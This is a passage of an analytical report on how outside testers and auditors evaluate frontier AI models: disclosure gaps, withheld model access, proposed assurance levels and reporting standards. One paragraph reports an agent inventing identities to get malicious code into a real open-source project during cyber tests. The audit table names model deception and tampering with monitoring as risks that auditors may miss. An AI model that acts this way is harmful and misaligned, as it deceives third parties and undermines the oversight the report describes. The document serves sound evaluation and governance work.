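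Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI only after the release on 25 March, although many readers would take the statement above to mean that the institute had tested the model before then. Google also named three of its other outside experts: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It did so five months after the release, and only after an open letter and questions from a journalist.

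The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the tests more fully, though it also reports that Google does not name the individual testers. Google chose civil society and commercial organisations for their expertise, and their tests covered autonomous systems, cybersecurity, societal risk, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The deepest access was through an API with the safety filters off, and the longest continuous access lasted between three and five weeks. The testers finished after Google had deployed the model broadly inside the company.

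The outside testers had a version labeled "Preview 05-06". The label appears to be a date, which would put that version six weeks after the public first got Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testing it can count as "pre-deployment" only if deployment means something later than the first public preview. The lawmakers had anticipated this problem and asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible.

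When a developer names an outside tester, readers can look up the tester's expertise and check whether it has published anything itself. A named tester can also object publicly if the developer misdescribes its work, while an anonymous tester would first have to reveal that it was involved, which its contract may forbid.

Google's August statement to Fortune gives the model version only vaguely, as "Gemini 2.5", and omits the other five items. The Future of Life Institute's summary states the version, the access and the scope, and gives a range for the time.

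Google has since made outside testing a regular part of its reports. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate headings for independent external testing under chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Each of these passages is about a page long, in a report of more than 90 pages. The assessment of whether the model has the capabilities to escape human control has no such heading. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October 2026 that UK AISI was evaluating Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not say whether that work had started before the release.

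### More than 40 American evaluations without a list

CAISI's figure of more than 40 completed evaluations is even harder to interpret. NIST says some of them covered advanced models that remain unreleased, but it does not name any of the models. It gives the figure directly after a sentence about testing both before and after release, so readers can't tell how many of the evaluations came before release.

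The likely developers include the three companies that signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships, which date from 2024, were continuing on updated terms. OpenAI's reply about o3 probably identifies one of the evaluations, if CAISI counts work from before it changed its name. miclchen's list of testing times includes another, of Claude Opus 4.5.

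The announcement suggests why the results might stay private. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards. Detailed findings from such tests could help an attacker, and an unreleased model's name may be a commercial secret. But neither reason explains why CAISI could not publish a list of the released models it had tested, with the dates and general subject of each test. It has already published far more than that about o1 and Kimi K3.

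The announcement is vague about the outside testers' access and the scope of their tests. It omits the model version, the testing time, the reliability of the results and who controlled the text.

### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the British institute

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that UK AISI had not received the model before release, although comparable American organisations had. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete,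 later acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that it lacked access to Mythos 5.1.

Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reports that Anthropic declined to comment, but had said a week earlier that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but they had no confirmation. Anthropic later said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

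That describes the restriction but doesn't explain it. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that UK AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 even though that model had also been restricted to selected American organisations.

A possible explanation came in late September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. A senior US official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, it would also explain the case of Mythos 5.1. But UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September. Either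 the White House allowed UK AISI to test that model once American authorities had finished, or it did not apply the policy to every model.

In October the White House restored UK access to new AI models for safety tests after lobbying by Narayan, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan then announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. He named Gemini 4 Argon but did not specify all the models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Nobody has publicly confirmed that UK AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

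The institute still had some access to the model underlying Mythos 5.1, because Claude Fable 5.1, which is generally available, uses the same one. But Fable blocks some of the sensitive cyber and biology work that Mythos allows vetted researchers to do, and evaluators need to see that work to measure dangerous capabilities. A test after launch also comes too late to improve the defences that a model launches with. Anthropic had said in 2025 that findings from government testers led it to change its defences.

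UK AISI also had a particular reason to test this model. Weeks earlier, according to Ticong, it had reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs, and Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of those actions. In one case, an agent invented identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. Anthropic's assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. UK AISI was well placed to check whether its own tests showed the same improvement. Without its results, readers depend on Anthropic's figures, which the company cautions do not predict real-world behaviour.

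There was no British pre-release evaluation of Mythos 5.1, so all six items are absent. American testers could fill some of the gap, but Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, doubted they would fill all of it because he thought UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI.

### What a missing statement can mean

UK AISI published its results on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September. Almost three weeks earlier, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quoted a Cabinet Office spokesperson who confirmed that the institute had tested Astra. Until 28 September, the institute had published no results for Astra, which it had tested, or for Mythos 5.1, which it had not received. Readers could tell the two cases apart only because of a leak to a newspaper and the government's reply to it.

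Google's silence in April 2025 was just as hard to interpret. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser quoted by Fortune, suggested that either Google had not finished its safety testing or it was withholding the results. Google later told TIME that the British institute had not received the model until after the release, a third possible explanation in the institute's case. If a company had quietly left METR's four-company exercise, outsiders would have seen the same silence.

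Readers can infer little from the absence of a published statement, as an invented example shows. Suppose an institute tests 70 of 100 new models and finds something alarming in 14 of them. It publishes 50 of the 56 reassuring results and 7 of the 14 alarming ones. Readers have no statement on 43 models: 30 that the institute never tested, 6 with reassuring results and 7 with alarming ones. If a model has no published statement, the chance that the institute found something alarming in it is 7 in 43, or 16%.

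If readers learn that the institute did test a particular model, they can exclude the 30 untested ones, and the chance rises to seven in 13, or 54%. A developer that mentions an outside test without giving its results therefore invites more suspicion than a less open developer that never mentions the test. OpenAI took that risk when it listed the two institutes' work on o3.

The 54% depends on the institute publishing reassuring results more readily than alarming ones. If it published nothing about any model, a missing result would carry no information, and the chance for a tested model would stay at 14 in 70, or 20%. CAISI is probably closer to this case, because it has published so few of its evaluations. The lack of a published CAISI result is therefore not a reason to assume either good or bad news.

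### What developers have promised to disclose

A developer could remove most of this uncertainty at release by naming each outside tester and stating whether it had finished and whether its results would be published. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments already cover part of this. Google and the other signatories promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside organisations such as government institutes had taken part in testing. If Google had kept that promise when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, readers would have known in March that UK AISI had not yet tested the model, though not necessarily who the private testers were.

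The British lawmakers went further and asked for the name of every government agency and independent tester, the exact testing timelines, and safety reports on a fixed schedule. Meeting these requests would have settled the questions about Gemini 2.5 Pro. If OpenAI had met them too, readers would also have learned how long each tester had access to o3. But an evaluator's findings could still have stayed private.

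A right of access solves a different problem, which is that developers can choose who tests their models. The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access, but a developer could meet that requirement by admitting some evaluators and still exclude a particular government's institute. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to American organisations but not to the British institute. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute which relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. If testing were mandatory, a missing statement would no longer leave open the possibility that nobody had tested the model. Without a duty to publish, however, readers still could not tell whether a test was unfinished or its result had been suppressed.

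## How outside critics judged the statements

A duty to test and publish would leave open how good a test has to be. Critics have addressed that question by comparing AI evaluations with audits in older industries, grading the developers, and checking published reports against lists of what they should contain. Some of these critics are not strictly outsiders. Staff of METR and Apollo Research co-wrote the broadest critique, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions that METR staff contributed to two of the reporting standards.

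### What older industries have

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues claim in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in other fields. Their main example is the extensive use of non-public information by an independent auditor. A financial auditor reads the client's private records, while most AI evaluators get the same access as an ordinary user.

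They also found other features missing when they compared AI evaluation with finance, aviation, food safety and penetration testing (hired attempts to break into a client's computers). AI evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks, and often only days, whereas aviation certification takes months. AI developers often change a system without letting evaluators reassess it, but an aviation company that no longer meets the conditions of its certificate must apply to amend it. AI evaluators mostly test models, while financial auditors examine a company's internal controls as well as its accounts. Financial auditors must also avoid depending on one client, and rules elsewhere typically set the warning level at 10% or 15% of annual fees, whereas AI evaluators need the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model.

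The paper describes the field as of December 2025. Its authors relied on their own experience where they lacked published sources, and several of them work for organisations that could gain from more auditing. Much of the public record still supports their complaints. For example, UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI had to approve METR's reports. The complaint about goodwill still holds, but two others are now partly out of date. In 2026 METR assessed the agents inside four companies instead of a single model, and OpenAI and Anthropic began to host evaluators for longer stays.

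Brundage and colleagues are critical of how the older industries handle auditing and certification. They cite Enron and Wirecard to show what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against letting a company certify itself. They also concede that financial auditors have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a broader literature review, similarly found that new safety practices for frontier AI often don't align with established risk management and may even undermine it. The review covers the whole risk management process, from planning to mitigation, so it supports the general complaint more than any specific criticism of evaluators.

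### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how far a reader can rely on an audit. The access levels AL1 to AL3 describe what an evaluator can see and do. The assurance levels also depend on what the auditor did with that access and how much they had to take on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can use | What could still escape the auditor | Estimated cost |
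|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, its chain of thought, a switch for the safety classifiers, and some private information about that system | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, incident records, and staff interviews | Secret training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
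| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Wholly new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The paper calls its cost estimates loose and very uncertain. It describes AAL-1 as achievable at the time of writing and projects that AAL-2 would be achievable by early or mid-2026. It says AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

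The higher levels cover the whole company because an auditor can be right about one model and still mislead readers about the developer. The developer might relax a filter soon after the test, or internally run a more dangerous model that the auditor never saw. If a thief copies the model's weights, the safeguards on the public product don't restrict how the copy is used. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for mistakes in which an auditor treats one part as if it represented the whole.

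### METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as an example

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's pre-release reports on OpenAI models differ in kind from that review, but the one on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fits most of the AAL-1 description. METR had access to the checkpoints and some visible reasoning, and it received assurances from OpenAI that it did not verify. Auditors at AAL-1 also take a company's formal statements largely at face value.

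METR's evaluation doesn't fit AAL-1 perfectly. METR had two weeks, which is at the short end for that level, and it does not mention a way to switch off the classifiers. Its conclusion also went further than AAL-1 supports. In the paper's sample conclusion for AAL-1, a three-week test through an API finds no evidence of one specific ability, and nothing more is claimed. METR's conclusion also covered any model that OpenAI might develop in the next six months. Brundage and colleagues praise that forecast as a step towards assessing the company as a whole, but they also say that AAL-1 conclusions soon go out of date and reveal little about the company.

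An AAL-2 audit would have let METR check some of what it took on trust. METR would have rerun a sample of OpenAI's internal tests and confirmed that the model it tested was the one OpenAI deployed. It could also have searched samples of the training logs for signs that OpenAI had trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR most needed assurance that OpenAI had not done this.

Many other tests, such as METR's of o1-preview and GPT-4.5, would fall short of AAL-1 on time alone.

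The levels rate the auditor's confidence, which can be much higher than a reader's. METR's November study of Anthropic was closer to AAL-2 in length and access, but because Anthropic redacted parts of it, readers could check less of it than they could for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

### Grades for the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers instead of individual tests. Its reviewers assess nine companies across six domains. Outside testing counts towards the Risk Assessment domain, which OpenAI led. The institute attributes that lead to a broader suite of evaluations and "diverse engagement with external testing". Anthropic led the other five domains.

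Anthropic got an overall grade of C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the underlying scores as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, and cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any individual model performs.

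The index is useful for showing which companies allow outside testing at all. It is a weaker guide to the quality of that testing, because a company can have many testers but give them poor terms. For example, none of the five testers OpenAI listed for o3 had the model for more than three weeks at a stretch. If reviewers reward a diversity of testers, a developer could improve its standing by adding another tester on the same terms.

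Reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios. Outside testing is also mostly voluntary, so a company that does well on it one year could do much less of it the next.

### Developers' reports against a checklist

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist of what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological tests. The developers wrote all three reports themselves, so the findings apply to developers' reporting, not to statements by METR, UK AISI or any other evaluator.

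STREAM has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives. For most tests, two analysts independently rated each relevant criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three authors then discussed disagreements and sent the ratings to the companies for comment before finalising them.

Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were partially met. No report met the remaining seven, which include giving an example question, fully describing the elicitation, and stating what result would prove the conclusion wrong. Individual tests were reported less completely. OpenAI's best-reported test at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's five of 19.

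These numbers are a little unfair to the three companies, because STREAM did not exist when they published their reports. Reed and colleagues also chose the reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, so other developers would probably have done worse.

The comparison excludes red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people, so it covers little of what outside evaluators do. But one example shows how an outsider can correct a developer's result. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test when the model had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to find every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden a real improvement in a dangerous field.

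If a developer's report left out a detail for stated security reasons, Reed and colleagues still counted the detail as disclosed when a third party had attested to it. The rule is sensible, but it relies on the third party having seen the evidence and being free to object.

### What two standards ask of evaluators

AEF-1 is written for outside evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group founded in December 2025 whose members include METR and SecureBio. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is advice for anyone who publishes an evaluation. The table compares the two documents on the six items, using Brundage and colleagues' description of AEF-1.

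| Item | AEF-1, as described by Brundage and colleagues | Canadian advice |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Not mentioned | Yes, with settings such as the system prompt |
| Access | Yes, including its limits | Partly, through the test settings |
| Time | Not mentioned | No |
| Scope | Yes | Yes, with the purpose, the methods and the kind of use the test represents |
| Reliability of results | Not mentioned | Yes, with confidence intervals and known sources of error |
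| Control of the text | Yes, as constraints on publication | Only indirectly, through conflicts of interest |

AEF-1 concentrates on the relationship between evaluator and developer, and the Canadian advice concentrates on the measurement, so an evaluator who followed both would cover every item except time. Even STREAM covers only how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. This gap is odd because METR substantially raised o1-preview's scores by spending a few days on a better scaffold.

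The Canadian institute illustrates the need for confidence intervals with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its true score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right isn't clearly better. Several statements would not meet this part of the advice, including UK AISI's comparison of two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on its cyber ranges.

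AISI has publicised the Canadian advice as "a case for maximum transparency". Its own April post on Mythos Preview fell well short of that.

The advice makes exceptions for dangerous data, jailbreaks and a large part of the test questions, which evaluators should withhold while still describing how they built and checked the test. It also distinguishes between three audiences: the public, governments and other trusted bodies, and the developer, who may need the full details to fix a weakness. These exceptions mostly concern the design of a test, so they give little support to UK AISI's unexplained decision to withhold its biology findings in 2024.

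### Security, confidentiality and cost

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) set out the industry's position five months before the auditing paper, so it was responding to the general demand for outside scrutiny. It accepts that outsiders can confirm a developer's results, test a model with their own methods and supply missing expertise. But it sees their work only as a complement to internal safety processes, and it leaves the timing and depth of that work to the developer. For a model far from any dangerous threshold, it thinks a targeted check of the developer's own work may be enough.

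On security, the Forum wants developers to share only necessary information and to protect training data and model weights. It also wants assessors to prove that they can handle privileged access before they get it. The concern is legitimate, because a leaked model without safeguards could do real harm. Brundage and colleagues share it, and suggest that auditors work on company premises, on monitored devices or in secure testing environments. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried a system that protects both sides' secrets, though only with small models not in commercial use.

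Evaluators also have confidential material to protect. METR's tests, for example, lose their value if a developer keeps the tasks and trains on them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. The Forum's account of security covers only the developer's information.

Developers also defend confidentiality on commercial grounds, as Anthropic's McCandlish did after the November study. Brundage and colleagues accept that the public will often get only a summary or a redacted report. They propose that the auditor attest that the summary is fair, give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and send disputes about redactions to arbitration. They also believe that legitimate secrets account for only part of what public reports leave out. The six items support this view. Confidentiality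 can explain why a statement omits evidence, but disclosing that a test lasted ten days or that the developer had a veto would tell an attacker or competitor almost nothing.

Resources are a more practical obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum warns that fully repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing, and may be impossible if the methods depend on company secrets. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, nine AAL-1 audits, one for each report on METR's list for 2025, would cost between $2.7 million and $5.4 million. That is a large sum for METR, a nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies. METR was seeking donations at the time and wrote that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

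If developers paid their auditors directly, they would recreate the dependence that damaged financial auditing. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund instead, which the Forum would help start. Brundage and colleagues also mention payment by insurers and an industry-wide levy, but they don't yet recommend any one funding method because there is little evidence on which works best.

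### Whether candour is enough

The two sides agree that some secrecy is reasonable and that evaluators should disclose weak terms, but they disagree about what the disclosure achieves. METR's practice with OpenAI implies that an evaluation on weak terms is worth publishing if readers know the terms. Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to have good grounds for trusting a developer's safety claims, and argue that public transparency alone can't provide them because many of the important details are confidential and take expertise to interpret.

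An evaluator who admits that a test was weak keeps readers from relying too much on a clean result, but only a stronger test can justify greater confidence. A candid statement can therefore be trustworthy and still give little assurance about the model, which matters most when the evaluator reports that a risk is low.

METR's best argument is that strict terms from the start might have led to fewer evaluations. The critics can reply that caveats are often left out, as Apollo Research's were when Anthropic cited "external testing" of Claude Opus 4.6 as evidence of alignment. Financial auditors have a similar problem, which Brundage and colleagues call the "expectations gap". The public believes an audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less.

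An assurance level printed at the top of a report might survive better than a page of caveats. But the label "AAL-1 audit" could also mislead people because, as the authors concede, some other fields would not call such limited work an audit. METR was more careful than its critics on this point, because it told readers not to rely on its Sol evaluation as oversight.
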